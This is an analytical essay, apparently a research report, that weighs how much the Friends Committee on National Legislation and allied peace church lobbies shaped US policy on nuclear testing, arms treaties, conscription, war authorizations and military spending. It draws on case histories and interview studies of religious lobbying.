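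Goodby's account does leave room for the Quakers to have influenced the treaty indirectly. He thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have slipped to Kennedy's second term. If FCNL helped to save the agency's research powers in 1961, it may therefore have contributed to the treaty as well. But it is uncertain whether FCNL did help, and Goodby had worked at the agency he praises, much as Wilson had at FCNL.

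SANE and Women Strike for Peace were also campaigning against testing, with far more people than FCNL. *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, a Stanford University study, found that citizens' movements affected policy in every case it examined, though by different mechanisms. This suggests that the treaty was not purely the work of diplomats, but with these larger groups campaigning, it might have come about without FCNL.

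Histories of the negotiations can easily miss the work of a small lobby. The interviewees whom Jacobson and Stein name are presidents' advisers, diplomats, defence officials and scientists. They would remember the British ambassador, but might well not remember who had visited a wavering senator. So their silence about Quakers is only weak evidence against Quaker influence. The margin is stronger evidence, because 15 senators would have had to switch to defeat the treaty. FCNL also does not claim credit for the treaty in its own list.

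### A moratorium in 1992 and a defeat in 1999

American testing moved underground and continued for 29 years. In the 1980s peace groups kept asking for it to stop. A leaflet from American Jewish Archives (1985) proposed that both superpowers end all tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

Congress finally acted in 1992. On 4 June the House voted for a one-year halt to nuclear testing, according to the League of Conservation Voters. Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat, had proposed the halt as an amendment to the defence authorization bill. In the Senate, Mark Hatfield of Oregon offered an amendment to the Energy Department's funding bill on 3 August, co-sponsored by George Mitchell, James Exon, Carl Levin and Paul Wellstone. The amendment, as printed in the Congressional Record, barred spending money from that act or any other on a nuclear test unless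 the test met the amendment's conditions.

Those conditions were a compromise. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* says the Senate's version stopped all tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for safety and reliability before ending them after 30 September 1996, unless former Soviet states tested again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*, the president also had to report on how he would achieve a comprehensive treaty by that date. President Bush opposed the limits but signed the bill that October.

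Outside evidence for the peace churches' influence is stronger here. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that disarmament and religious groups mobilized constituents across the country before the House vote. Kopetski himself had joined protests at the Nevada test site. In the Senate, the sponsors won over Exon, a hawkish Nebraska Democrat, and rewrote the bill, as a group that needed votes from outside its own camp would have wanted. But the Bulletin does not single out Quakers, Mennonites or Brethren, and "religious groups" could refer to Catholic bishops as easily as to FCNL.

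FCNL had an ideally placed friend in Hatfield, who used to telephone Snyder, but Snyder had retired two years earlier. The friendship could give FCNL good information and access to the negotiations, but it could not add a vote, because Hatfield needed no persuading.

Events abroad had made the vote much easier. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) notes that Mikhail Gorbachev had already announced a Soviet halt to testing, which Russia continued, and that François Mitterrand had announced a French one. By 1 July the Senate measure had 52 co-sponsors, a majority, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Boris Yeltsin, whose country could not afford more tests, told congressional leaders that he was disappointed by Bush's refusal to stop. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney argued that a halt would not discourage Iraq or North Korea from building weapons, but the majority leader favored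 a halt and the Cold War had ended.

The four tests therefore give mixed results. Peace groups had asked for a halt well beforehand, and Congress passed a qualified version. Independent observers credit religious groups as a class. But with 68 votes in the Senate and rival nuclear powers already refraining from testing, the moratorium would probably have passed without FCNL.

The law allowed President Clinton to conduct tests from July 1993, and Britain, which tested its own weapons at the Nevada site, wanted him to. The Independent's *Clinton to extend ban on nuclear testing* reported that he was about to drop plans to resume testing early, despite intense private lobbying by the British. Britain lost the argument to American peace groups even though it was a close ally with embassies, scientists and daily access, which makes it hard to give access alone much credit for outcomes.

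In 1996 Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion. His energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, believed the moratorium had helped make the treaty possible. Exon quoted her in the Congressional Record that year as saying the moratorium had made "a significant contribution" to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty would have made permanent what AFSC asked Kennedy for in 1961.

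The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. It received 48 votes, 19 short of the number needed, and only four came from Republicans. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had held the treaty up for two years before his party's leaders agreed to a vote at short notice.

Helms had already removed ACDA, one of the test ban treaty's defenders. Krepon recounts that Helms let a chemical weapons treaty out of his committee only after the Clinton administration agreed to merge the agency into the State Department. ACDA closed in April 1999, six months before the vote on the test ban. It might not have changed any votes had it survived, but the agency that Quakers had supported in 1961 could no longer argue for the treaty they wanted most.

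The Senate's defeat of a permanent test ban treaty in 1999 helps to show what a lobby can't do. In 1992, 68 senators had voted to limit nuclear tests, enough to approve a treaty. Seven years later, the peace churches still wanted limits on testing, but the treaty received 20 fewer votes. Republicans had won control of the Senate in 1994, and a permanent treaty was a larger commitment than a moratorium with exceptions. FCNL's permanent office kept lobbying through both votes but could not hold the coalition together. FCNL's list of its achievements from its founding to 2016 has no entry for 1999, so a reader who relied on such a list would think that FCNL rarely lost.

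### The bunker buster and the replacement warhead

FCNL's most specific claim of success concerns two weapons the George W. Bush administration wanted. The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, or "bunker buster", was a plan to adapt a nuclear bomb to burrow into the ground and destroy deeply buried targets. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a programme to design a new warhead to replace ageing ones without test explosions.

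David Culp led FCNL's work on both. FCNL's *David Culp* calls him "instrumental" in cancelling four weapons facilities and four weapons programmes, including these two. It also claims that he and his assistant were two of only four registered lobbyists on nuclear weapons in Congress. If that is right, it matters a great deal for the counterfactual, because very few other people could have done his job. The figure presumably counts only lobbyists working for arms control, since it is hard to believe if it includes those working for arms manufacturers.

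The list covers Culp's whole career, not just his time at FCNL. President George H. W. Bush cancelled one of the four weapons, a short-range nuclear missile for aircraft, in 1991. According to FCNL's *David Marshall Culp Jr. In Memoriam*, Culp led its nuclear work for more than 15 years before his death in 2017, so he probably started there around 2001.

The bunker buster lost its money in stages:

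- In the bills for fiscal year 2004, House and Senate negotiators reduced the research money.
- For fiscal year 2005, a House subcommittee removed it entirely and prevailed in the final bill.
- For fiscal year 2006, the Senate and the administration gave in, and the money disappeared again.

David Hobson, an Ohio Republican, did the most to remove it. He chaired the House subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's spending bill, which pays for warheads. In June 2004 he cut $96 million in nuclear projects, including work on "mini-nukes" and faster preparation for tests, according to *New Nuke Research Blown Up* (2004). He prevailed that year over opposition from the Senate and the White House, according to AIP's *Rep. David Hobson on Administration's Nuclear Weapons Initiatives* (2005). AIP's *No Nuclear "Bunker Buster" Money in FY 2006 DOE Funding Bill* (2005) reported that his opponents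 had accepted his position by October 2005.

Hobson was not a pacifist. Mother Jones (2008) described him as a wealthy businessman with four military bases in his district, who had fought for more armoured vehicles in Iraq and kept a sign about the national debt on his desk. At a hearing in March 2004, he told the energy secretary that he could hardly imagine the country using a nuclear weapon again. The Arms Control Association also quotes his Senate counterpart, Pete Domenici, usually a staunch supporter of the Energy Department, as "surprised" to find nearly $500 million for the weapon in future budgets. The cost seems to have bothered both men at least as much as the morality.

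Culp was involved early enough to have influenced the outcome. Sojourners' *No Nukes Good Nukes* quotes him on the fiscal 2004 cuts, two years before the final decision, saying that members of both parties were questioning the administration's plans. He wanted the funding eliminated and Congress eliminated all of it, an unusually close match between a pacifist lobby's goal and the result. Carnegie Endowment (2005), an independent source, gives much of the credit to Hobson, and adds that public interest groups, former officers and former weapons designers had campaigned against the weapon for four years. Culp was one of many people who fit that description.

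Culp quite possibly gave Hobson's staff an argument or a figure that they used. An expert lobbyist can help a subcommittee chairman who has a large budget to read and dislikes waste, but such a chairman might also have found nearly $500 million in a five-year plan by himself. Testimony from Hobson's staff would be better evidence on this point than tributes from FCNL.

The replacement warhead is weaker evidence of FCNL's influence. Hobson had at first promoted the programme as a more sensible option than the weapons he was cutting. Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007 and left the programme out of the fiscal 2008 spending law that December. By then, government scientific advisers had concluded that the plutonium cores of existing warheads would last for many more decades, which removed much of the reason for replacing the warheads. Culp worked against the programme throughout,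 but the election and the scientists' report could well have been enough to end it.

### New START, 2010

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Of the treaties here, it gave a lobby the best chance of deciding the outcome, because it would have failed if seven senators had switched their votes. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, and supporters needed at least seven of them, so a small office with volunteers in the right states could have concentrated on those thirteen.

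FCNL claims in its list of achievements that it "directs the advocacy that leads to Senate ratification", but it does not name a senator who changed his mind or an ally who agrees that it was in charge. The list also misdates the 1986 Reykjavik summit to 1985, so it isn't a careful record. FCNL may well have coordinated the religious groups or chaired meetings of lobbyists, as Snyder said it often did, but that is less than directing everyone who wanted the treaty.

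The Obama administration was negotiating with the same Republicans, and to win their votes it promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain and build nuclear weapons. The defence secretary and senior military leaders also backed the treaty. FCNL got the reductions it had lobbied for, along with a good deal of spending it opposed. The Senate did what FCNL had asked, but the only evidence for FCNL's part in this is its own account.

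### Compensation for radiation exposure, 2025

Since 1990 the United States has paid people who developed certain illnesses after living downwind of its nuclear tests or working in its uranium industry. The programme stopped taking claims in 2024, when its authority expired. In July 2025 Congress revived it in a tax and spending act and extended it to more places, including parts of New Mexico near the site of the first nuclear test.

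Legis1 reports that the payment doubled from $50,000 to $100,000, and describes this as momentum for a cause FCNL had long supported. It also calls the provision bipartisan, which is only partly true, because members of both parties had backed earlier versions but every Democrat who voted on the final act opposed it. The provision needed a Republican champion and had one in Josh Hawley of Missouri, whose constituents had lived near radioactive waste from the weapons programme. Navajo uranium workers and other affected communities had been pressing Congress for years.

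FCNL's lobbying filing for July to September 2025 lists a bill to renew compensation, and the new law delivered much of what the campaign wanted. Most of the work was over by then, so the filing is poor evidence of FCNL's part in it. No one who took part in the negotiations has publicly said that Quakers were decisive, and Hawley's bargaining position in a closely divided Senate is enough on its own to explain the outcome.

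### Treaties and testing in late 2026

New START, which set the last legally binding limits on American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension. FCNL therefore has no treaty to defend in the Senate.

The testing question is more urgent. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. People who feared a return to explosive testing had reason to want a firmer guarantee than Wright's statement, because he worked for Trump.

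The 1992 law is weaker than its reputation suggests. It banned U.S. explosive tests after September 1996 unless another country conducted one, so the ban lapsed when India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The United States has signed the CTBT but never ratified it. The halt that began in 1992 has rested largely on the choices of successive presidents, and *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary of the U.S. Explosive Nuclear Testing Moratorium* therefore called for more work to formalize it. NTI, the nuclear security group that published the statement on its website, has also organized business leaders, community groups and elected officials in Nevada against renewed tests. They have more at risk than most because the test site is in their state.

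FCNL now lobbies on the No Nuclear Testing Act, which is aimed at the same gap. It has also lobbied on a bill to keep artificial intelligence from launching nuclear weapons and on the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would stop a president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war. Legis1 contrasts these efforts with a proposed defence budget of $1.01 trillion for fiscal 2026, with an extra $12.9 billion for nuclear forces, and a Congress that mostly favours higher military spending.

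The president could veto any of these three bills. Hatfield's method is more promising because it puts a ban on spending for nuclear tests into an appropriations bill that the president needs for other reasons, as happened in 1992. Before the bill was written, FCNL would have to find a member of the right spending committee who was willing to fight for the ban.

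## Case histories on conscription, war powers and military spending

Conscription affected the peace churches more directly than nuclear weapons did, because the government wanted to draft their sons. FCNL's first large campaign was also about conscription. Since then, FCNL has tried to cut off money for a war, repeal old war authorizations and shrink the military budget. It has had much more success with single measures than with the budget.

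### Universal Military Training, 1944 to 1952

Universal Military Training (UMT) was a plan to make nearly every able-bodied young man train with the armed forces for six months to a year and then remain available as a reserve. Unlike draftees, the trainees would have stayed civilians. Army leaders began campaigning for the plan in 1943, and President Truman took it up in 1945. The historian Amy Rutenberg reports in The National WWII Museum's *Military Service and the Draft Post-World War II* that Gallup polls from 1945 to 1956 consistently found more than 65% in favour. But UMT's opponents were willing to campaign over it, and most of its supporters were not.

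FCNL's campaign against conscription was most intense between June 1947 and June 1948. By 22 April 1948 it had raised a special fund of $28,715 for the campaign, about half as much as its total spending of $56,689 in 1947–48. Its staff gave out 40,000 copies of voting records, sent "flash letters" to 100 organisations, toured nine western states and found witnesses for congressional hearings. They worked with church, farm, labour and school groups, and took a leading part in the Consultative Peace Council, where pacifist organisations coordinated their plans. A former FCNL staff member recalled in Friends Journal that Quakers of all ages came from across the country to tramp around Capitol Hill.

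Supporters of universal military training (UMT) had far more money than its opponents. The Army set up a model training unit at Fort Knox, Kentucky, and brought in hundreds of reporters and civic leaders to see it. Truman appointed a commission of well-known civilians, which unanimously endorsed UMT in 1947. Congress let the wartime draft expire that year, in theory to clear the way for the new system.

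Congress never set the new system up, and FCNL now lists "defeating mandatory military training" among its early achievements. Some outside evidence supports giving it part of the credit. In 1947 The Harvard Crimson reported that violent opposition to the previous year's bill, "chiefly from educators and clergymen", had forced Truman to compromise and appoint his commission. The student newspaper had no reason to flatter the churches, and its report suggests that they helped delay UMT by at least a year, though it does not single out Quakers.

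The delay mattered because the case for UMT weakened while Congress waited. In late 1947 a study by Thomas Finletter recommended relying on air power and greatly expanding the Air Force. Vanhoy (1967) argues in *Universal Military Training* that this report, together with liberal groups' earlier objections, practically killed the plan. Defense Secretary James Forrestal then had to settle a quarrel between the Army and the Air Force. He gave the Air Force a modest expansion and accepted a draft in place of UMT.

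Events in Europe pushed Congress the same way. When communists took power in Czechoslovakia in early 1948, the US armed forces were almost 150,000 men short, and Truman asked Congress to restore the draft. *Every Citizen a Soldier* (Taylor, 2014) describes a "paradox of preparedness" in which the War Department had convinced people that the danger was urgent, but universal military training (UMT) could only build a reserve for later. According to Taylor's dissertation on the same campaign, UMT's supporters eventually had to admit that it would do little for immediate security. Congress chose the draft, which supplied soldiers at once.

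The coalition did not defeat UMT by itself in 1948, and UMT's defeat was hardly a victory for Quakers, who got a draft instead. Western Friend's *Richmond Anti-Draft Declaration of 1948* (2021), a reprint of advice that American Quakers issued that year, told members not to unite with either a draft or UMT. The new draft law did recognise the rights of conscience more broadly, the part of the outcome closest to what FCNL had asked for.

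The opposition also included people FCNL could not have organised. The National Council Against Conscription, a separate group, had been lobbying Congress since December 1945. Senator Robert Taft of Ohio and other conservatives thought compulsory peacetime training gave the government too much power. Civil rights advocates opposed UMT because the camps would be racially segregated, while segregationists threatened to oppose any version with integrated camps. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who chaired the House subcommittee on War Department spending, believed that UMT would weaken national defence and preferred a strong regular army. Educators were divided, although The Harvard Crimson had listed them among the main opponents. The newspaper reported that in 1948 the president of Harvard and 20 other college heads endorsed UMT shortly after a group led by Albert Einstein had denounced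 it.

UMT came back during the Korean War, and Congress approved it "in principle" in 1951, leaving the details to a later bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Vinson Plans UMT Bill Vote By Feb. 26th* reported that the House Armed Services Committee backed the operating rules in early 1952 by 27 votes to 7. On the floor that March, the committee's chairman, Carl Vinson, tried to save the bill with an amendment to delay training until the draft ended and to end the programme in 1958. Dewey Short of Missouri replied that if the country never began UMT, it would not have to end it. The House then defeated the bill by voting 236 to 162 to send it back to committee.

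Thirty-seven members would have had to switch sides to save the bill, too many for one small lobby to account for. Time, which supported UMT, blamed the Pentagon for weakening the plan through repeated compromises, and noted that the Korean War draft had taken nearly all the young men who might have trained. But opponents had forced many of those compromises. The most defensible version of FCNL's claim is that a coalition it belonged to kept UMT from passing in 1946 and 1947, when UMT had its best chance, and that military events were mostly responsible for its failure after that.

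### The North Atlantic Treaty, 1949

FCNL tried to use the same methods in 1949 against the treaty that created NATO. The former staff member who wrote for Friends Journal thought Wilson had not fully persuaded the few Quakers at FCNL's annual meeting to oppose the treaty. Wilson went ahead anyway, and he and the staff member wrote a 32-page pamphlet of 22 questions and answers. The staff member took the manuscript to a historian to ask whether people would laugh at it. They printed a copy for every senator and offered the pamphlet to Quaker meetings for 25 cents. FCNL also prepared Henry Cadbury, a prominent Quaker, to testify before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

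The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13. The staff member wrote, "We never had a chance," but added that they had been right to try.

Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so opponents could have blocked this one with 32 votes, but they were 19 short. FCNL had hardly any allies to help it take advantage of that rule. It also had less standing on the alliance than on conscription. Senators expected Quakers to have views on drafting pacifists, whom the 1940 law already accommodated, but few had any reason to consult them about defending western Europe.

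Opposing NATO was consistent with FCNL's belief that someone should argue for distant goals before they are achievable. The pamphlet may have influenced readers in ways that votes would not show. But the United States is still in NATO more than 75 years later, so it is hard to count the campaign as an early step towards a win.

### Military aid to South Vietnam

FCNL makes a larger claim about the 1970s, saying that Edward Snyder led efforts to cancel $474 million in appropriations for the South Vietnamese military, "expediting an end to the U.S. war in Vietnam". If true, this would be among the most important achievements of any peace church lobby.

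FCNL gives no date or bill number for the cut and names no member of Congress who changed sides. To show that Snyder led the effort, a historian would want letters between him and the members who proposed the cut, or testimony from another group in the coalition that he was in charge. Snyder had the access to lead it, and his long service made him a natural coordinator of other lobbies. But years of protest, the cost of the war and the withdrawal of American combat troops in 1973 had already made Congress reluctant to pay for more. Aid also needed new appropriations, so opponents could win by blocking them.

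The effect of the cut on the war is even harder to establish. The war ended in April 1975 because North Vietnam defeated the South. A shortage of American money and ammunition may have hastened that defeat, but historians also blame the South's leadership and its army's mistakes. If the cut mattered, "expediting an end" to the war meant helping North Vietnam win, though FCNL would presumably not describe its achievement that way. Without a source outside FCNL, the claim is only a lead for research.

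### Repealing the Iraq war authorizations

When Congress authorizes a war, the authorization stays in force until Congress repeals it. In 1991 Congress authorized the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 2002 it authorized the invasion of Iraq. Both laws outlasted the wars. FCNL wanted them repealed because a later president could use them to justify a new war. In 2020 President Trump cited the 2002 law as his authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

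The repeal took more than six years from the first House vote, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025):

- In 2019 the House put a repeal of the 2002 law into its defence authorization bill, but the final version left it out.
- After the Soleimani strike in 2020, the House passed a separate repeal. Trump opposed it, and the Republican Senate never took it up.
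- The House voted for repeal again in 2021 and 2022.
- In March 2023 the Senate, now under Democratic control, voted to repeal both the 1991 and 2002 laws, but the repeal went no further that year.
- In 2025 the Senate added the repeal of both laws to its defence authorization bill by unanimous consent. The House bill also contained a repeal, so the negotiators kept it.

Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2025, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). It was the first time since 1971 that Congress had repealed a war authorization. Heather Brandon-Smith, who directs FCNL's foreign policy lobbying, called it "a huge win" in an April newsletter from FCNL (2026).

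FCNL had asked early for exactly this repeal, but many other people also claimed credit. The Senate sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Issues Statement on NDAA* (2025), Rep. Gregory Meeks credited Barbara Lee, the former California representative whose stand against war in 2001 had also inspired FCNL. In *Rep. Roy Celebrates the Repeal of the 1991, 2002 Authorizations* (2025), Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, said he had personally worked on the repeal during the negotiations.

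Conservative organisations had also joined the campaign. The Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* said that the think tank had supported repeal for over five years. Concerned Veterans for America's *CVA Applauds Final Passage of FY2026 NDAA as Major Victory* welcomed repeal as a step towards a more restrained foreign policy. Either group's support could protect a Republican who worried about looking weak in a way that a Quaker endorsement would not have.

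These allies make it hard to argue that the repeal depended on FCNL, but FCNL may still have helped. The House first voted for repeal in 2019, around the time Heritage began to support it or a little before, so someone other than Heritage had been working to persuade Democrats in the earlier years. FCNL also had a permanent office, so when the effort failed each year from 2019 to 2023, its staff could start again without rebuilding an organisation. FCNL most plausibly contributed by helping to keep the proposal ready until Republicans could accept it.

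They could accept the repeal partly because it changed so little. In Ripon Advance's *Young’s amendment to NDAA becomes law, repeals military force against Iraq*, Young calls it "legislative hygiene". In his first term, Trump had threatened to veto a repeal, but he made no public comment on this one. On a Lawfare podcast, Loren Voss gave a more serious reason, saying members of both parties worried that a president might stretch the 2002 law even further than presidents already had.

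Congress was less firm about the fighting already under way. In late 2025, two measures to stop Trump's attacks on alleged drug boats or prevent strikes on Venezuela failed to advance in the Senate. The House rejected two similar resolutions. The 2001 authorization, which presidents have used for counterterrorism operations around the world, also remained in force.

The repeal did not prevent war with Iran either. The lobby had removed one legal excuse for such a war, but less than a year later the president had gone to war without it. By 30 October 2026, FCNL was asking Congress, in *In its Final Days, this Congress Can Take Bold Steps for Peace* (2026), to use the next defence bill to end the unauthorized war, or at least to stop paying for it, and put the cost at over $1 billion a day.

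### Military spending and the peace tax fund

FCNL and the other peace church offices have opposed large military budgets throughout their existence, but Congress has kept passing them. Direct attempts to cut the total usually fail badly. In July 2020, for instance, both chambers rejected amendments to cut the Pentagon budget by a tenth, by margins of more than three to one. A member of Congress can vote against one missile and still claim to support the armed forces, but a vote to cut everything by a tenth, including bases and factories at home, is harder to explain.

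National defence spending for fiscal 2026 rose by more than 17% to $1.05 trillion, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026). This is the largest full-year total yet. Regular appropriations provided $893 billion. The rest, about $156 billion for the Pentagon and nuclear weapons, came from the tax and spending act of July 2025. The same act revived compensation for radiation victims, which FCNL had supported for years.

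Some pacifists have tried to keep their own taxes from funding the military instead of trying to reduce military spending. Since the early 1970s, their allies in Congress have repeatedly introduced a peace tax fund bill, which would let conscientious objectors pay their taxes in full into a fund that could not be spent on the military. Neither chamber has passed it.

The peace tax bill would extend the logic of the draft exemption from serving in the military to paying for it. The change would be small, since the government would collect just as much tax and could make up the Pentagon's share from other people's taxes. That is also a weakness, because the bill offers nothing to taxpayers who want less military spending but have no religious objection to war. Opponents can add that people who object to other government programmes would soon want funds of their own. Most members of Congress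 probably find it hard to see the burden the bill would relieve, whereas a draft exemption spares a young man from being sent to fight.

The fight over fiscal 2027 began with a much larger request. According to a summary of his testimony on the website of the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Secretary Pete Hegseth defended a request of $1.5 trillion, including about $71 billion for nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The administration wanted Congress to approve about $1.15 trillion through regular appropriations, which need some Democratic votes in the Senate. The other $350 billion would go through reconciliation, a budget procedure that prevents a filibuster and lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority.

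Religious groups focused on the larger part. In a September 2026 letter, which appears in FCNL's *Faith Communities Urge Congress to Oppose the $1.15 Trillion Pentagon Budget* (2026), they argued that the United States already spends more on its military than the next nine countries combined and that the Pentagon has never passed an independent audit. They contrasted the increase with cuts to health care and to food assistance, which an estimated five million people were losing. Common Dreams' *150+ Groups to Congress* (2026) reports that in early December more than 150 organisations asked Congress to divert the increase to human needs.

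In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, Republican senators recommended $1.0727 trillion for the activities this bill covers, only about $25 million less than the president requested. (Military construction and nuclear warheads are in other bills.) But they objected to how the administration wanted to pay. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that they moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular appropriations, and that their House counterparts called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated".

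The November elections then threatened the increase more than any letter had. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027, so Republicans have only a few weeks to pass the $350 billion without them. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the total as the hardest issue in the negotiations and warned of a growing risk that Congress would fund the Pentagon for the whole year through a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly repeats the previous year's amounts. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes the senator as expecting Congress to settle the authorization and the spending bill together. In early December it had settled neither. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* reported that the stopgap then in force was due to expire on 11 December.

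Under a year-long stopgap funding bill, the peace lobbies could get their largest cut in military spending in decades without anyone in Congress voting specifically for a cut. The Pentagon said in February that it would spend all of its 2025 reconciliation money by the end of fiscal 2026. If Congress then renewed only the regular appropriations, national defence would get about $893 billion, 15% less than the year before. Congress could easily avoid this by adding exceptions or passing the $67 billion that the administration wants for operations against Iran. If the cut happened, the election and the deadlock would be enough to explain it, and FCNL would deserve no more credit than the other groups that signed letters.

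### Why some efforts won and others lost

Three features might explain the results: a narrow request, allies outside the churches, and a proposal that opponents only needed to block. The table leaves out aid to South Vietnam because FCNL's claim has too little detail to classify.

| Effort | Narrow request | Allies outside the churches | Needed only to be blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop UMT | Yes | Many, in both parties | Yes | UMT failed, but the draft returned |
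| Stop the NATO treaty | No | Few | Yes | Lost |
| Repeal the Iraq authorizations | Yes | Many, in both parties | No | Won |
| Create a peace tax fund | Yes | Few | No | Never passed |
| Cut the Pentagon budget | No | Many, mostly on the left | No | Lost |

Having allies in both parties best fits the pattern of successes and failures. The peace tax fund has failed for half a century even though it is a narrow request. Existing policy usually has an advantage, but that did not help those who opposed NATO, and the Iraq repeal succeeded even though it had to pass both chambers and get a president's signature. Having many allies is not enough unless they include people the other party listens to, so the 150 groups that wrote about the Pentagon budget may not succeed.

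Five cases cannot settle the matter, especially since the features depend on one another. Heritage could support the Iraq repeal because the request was narrow, but it would not have supported closing military bases. The president's attitude matters too. Kaine told Roll Call that a secret ballot on Venezuela would go something like 97 to 3 if senators did not fear Trump. That is surely an exaggeration, but such fear helps to explain why the same Senate could repeal an old authorization and leave current operations alone. A president's support is not always enough, though, since Truman wanted universal military training for years and never got it.

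If allies decide the outcome, a peace church lobby's influence depends largely on whether it recruited them. The Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL) worked with farm, labour and school groups against universal military training. But Taft and the segregationists had their own reasons for opposing it, as did the conservatives who wanted to repeal the laws authorizing force against Iraq. Evidence that FCNL had brought even one such ally into a campaign would reveal more about its influence than another count of its lobby visits.

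On the Pentagon budget, the religious groups are most likely to win over Republicans who dislike waste. Some House appropriators already object to funding routine weapons through reconciliation, though not to the amount. A bill that withheld any increase until the Pentagon passed an audit would fall far short of what the groups want, but it might attract a few members who would never sign their letter.

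## Interview studies and critics of the peace church lobbies

Lobbyists usually recruit allies and settle senators' doubts in private, so several researchers have asked the people involved. Allen Hertzke, a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma, interviewed religious lobbyists and congressional staff for *Representing God in Washington* (1988). *In Washington but not of It* (Hofrenning 1995) examines the tactics and politics of a similar range of offices, and *Wise as Serpents, Innocent as Doves* (Graber Miller 1996) covers only the MCC office. The Pew Research Center surveyed the whole field of religious lobbying in 2011 and revised its figures in 2012. Hertzke also led that research, so two of the four studies are largely one scholar's work.

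| Study | Sample | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hertzke | 30 religious lobbyists, plus congressional staff | Surveys of church members' opinions |
| Hofrenning | 32 religious offices in Washington | The offices' positions on five policy issues |
| Graber Miller | MCC's staff, four congressional staffers and the directors of two other church offices, among others | MCC's theology and history |
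| Pew Research Center | Interviews with leaders of 36 groups and questionnaires from 61 | Websites, tax filings and other records of 216 groups |

### Many visits, few close relationships

Of the 61 religious lobbies that answered Pew's questionnaire, 90% said they met policymakers in person, but only 15% called this their most frequent activity. The most common answer was informing their own constituents, at 41%. According to Eshleman's summary, Hofrenning found in the 1990s that 94% of religious groups contacted officials directly, but most of their lobbyists lacked the close personal relationships that make such contact effective.

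MCC's staff estimated that they spent 5% to 15% of their time talking directly with officials and about 70% educating Mennonites and helping those who wanted to approach the government themselves. Pew lists the Mennonites among the small denominations whose Washington offices tend to have five or fewer employees. In an office of five, 15% of total staff time equals three-quarters of one full-time lobbyist.

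Some individual lobbyists did win trust. In Hertzke's interviews, Senator Hatfield's legislative director paid tribute to FCNL's Edward Snyder and called him "trusted and dispassionate". Graber Miller's sources on the style of MCC's Delton Franz were four congressional staffers and two fellow church lobbyists, and his manner was described as "very soft" and "very low-key". Graber Miller connects the office's conduct with the Mennonite traditions of pacifism, humility and service. Eshleman doubts that these traditions made its conduct unusual, and a Senate committee staffer found other church offices refreshingly low-key too.

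The researchers claim much less about the lobbies' effect. Pew did not try to measure influence, and noted that political scientists have found this difficult or impossible for generations. Matthew Moen of the University of Maine thought Hofrenning had made a strong case that religious lobbies help to shape the political agenda, but Moen's comment appears among the publisher's endorsements of the book. Pew Research Center's *Event Transcript* (2011) records that Hertzke said at the survey's launch that his earlier research had shown that religious coalitions affected laws on religious freedom abroad, human trafficking, peace in Sudan and debt relief. None of these is an arms control measure. The religious freedom coalition also included evangelicals, Catholics, Jews, Buddhists and others, a wider range than the campaigns against the Pentagon budget have had.

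### Why both sides are generous

A lobbyist who told a researcher that visits to Congress changed nothing would weaken the case for funding the lobbyist's own office. Congressional staff lose nothing by praising a courteous Quaker, and they may need his help on the next bill. Hatfield's aide worked for one of the senators who agreed most with the peace churches.

Some of the harshest comments came from people Hertzke did not name. *Rendering To Caesar … And Bending His Ear*, Bandow's review of Hertzke's book, quotes a congressional staff member who said that the Lutheran Council, the National Council of Churches and the United Church of Christ had "become the butt of jokes". The staff member did not mention Quakers or Mennonites, but the remark suggests how differently staff may talk about church lobbyists when they speak anonymously.

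The results also depend on who replies. Pew sent its questionnaire to 148 groups, and only 61 returned it. Of those, 8% said they published scorecards on how members of Congress had voted, compared with 66% of religious lobbies in the survey results that Eshleman takes from Hofrenning. Some charities may have grown more nervous about election law between the two surveys, as MCC did, but the gap is so wide that the surveys probably covered different kinds of groups.

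Interviews record lobbying activity better than its results. FCNL's executive secretary told Pew that a campaign against torture had generated as many as 160,000 messages to Congress, although FCNL had only 60,000 people on its email list. That is impressive evidence of reach, but it doesn't show whether any member changed position. Even an honest aide cannot know how a senator would have voted without the lobbyist's visit, so some researchers have turned to experiments on access. Interviewers could learn more from the offices that listened to the Quakers and then voted against them.

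### Relief workers as witnesses

Churches have people in places where the State Department may have few. Hertzke argued at the Pew event that religious charities, schools and hospitals abroad often give policymakers information. A House Foreign Affairs Committee staff member told him in the 1980s that Lutherans, Catholics and Quakers made the most active use of their overseas connections to influence foreign policy.

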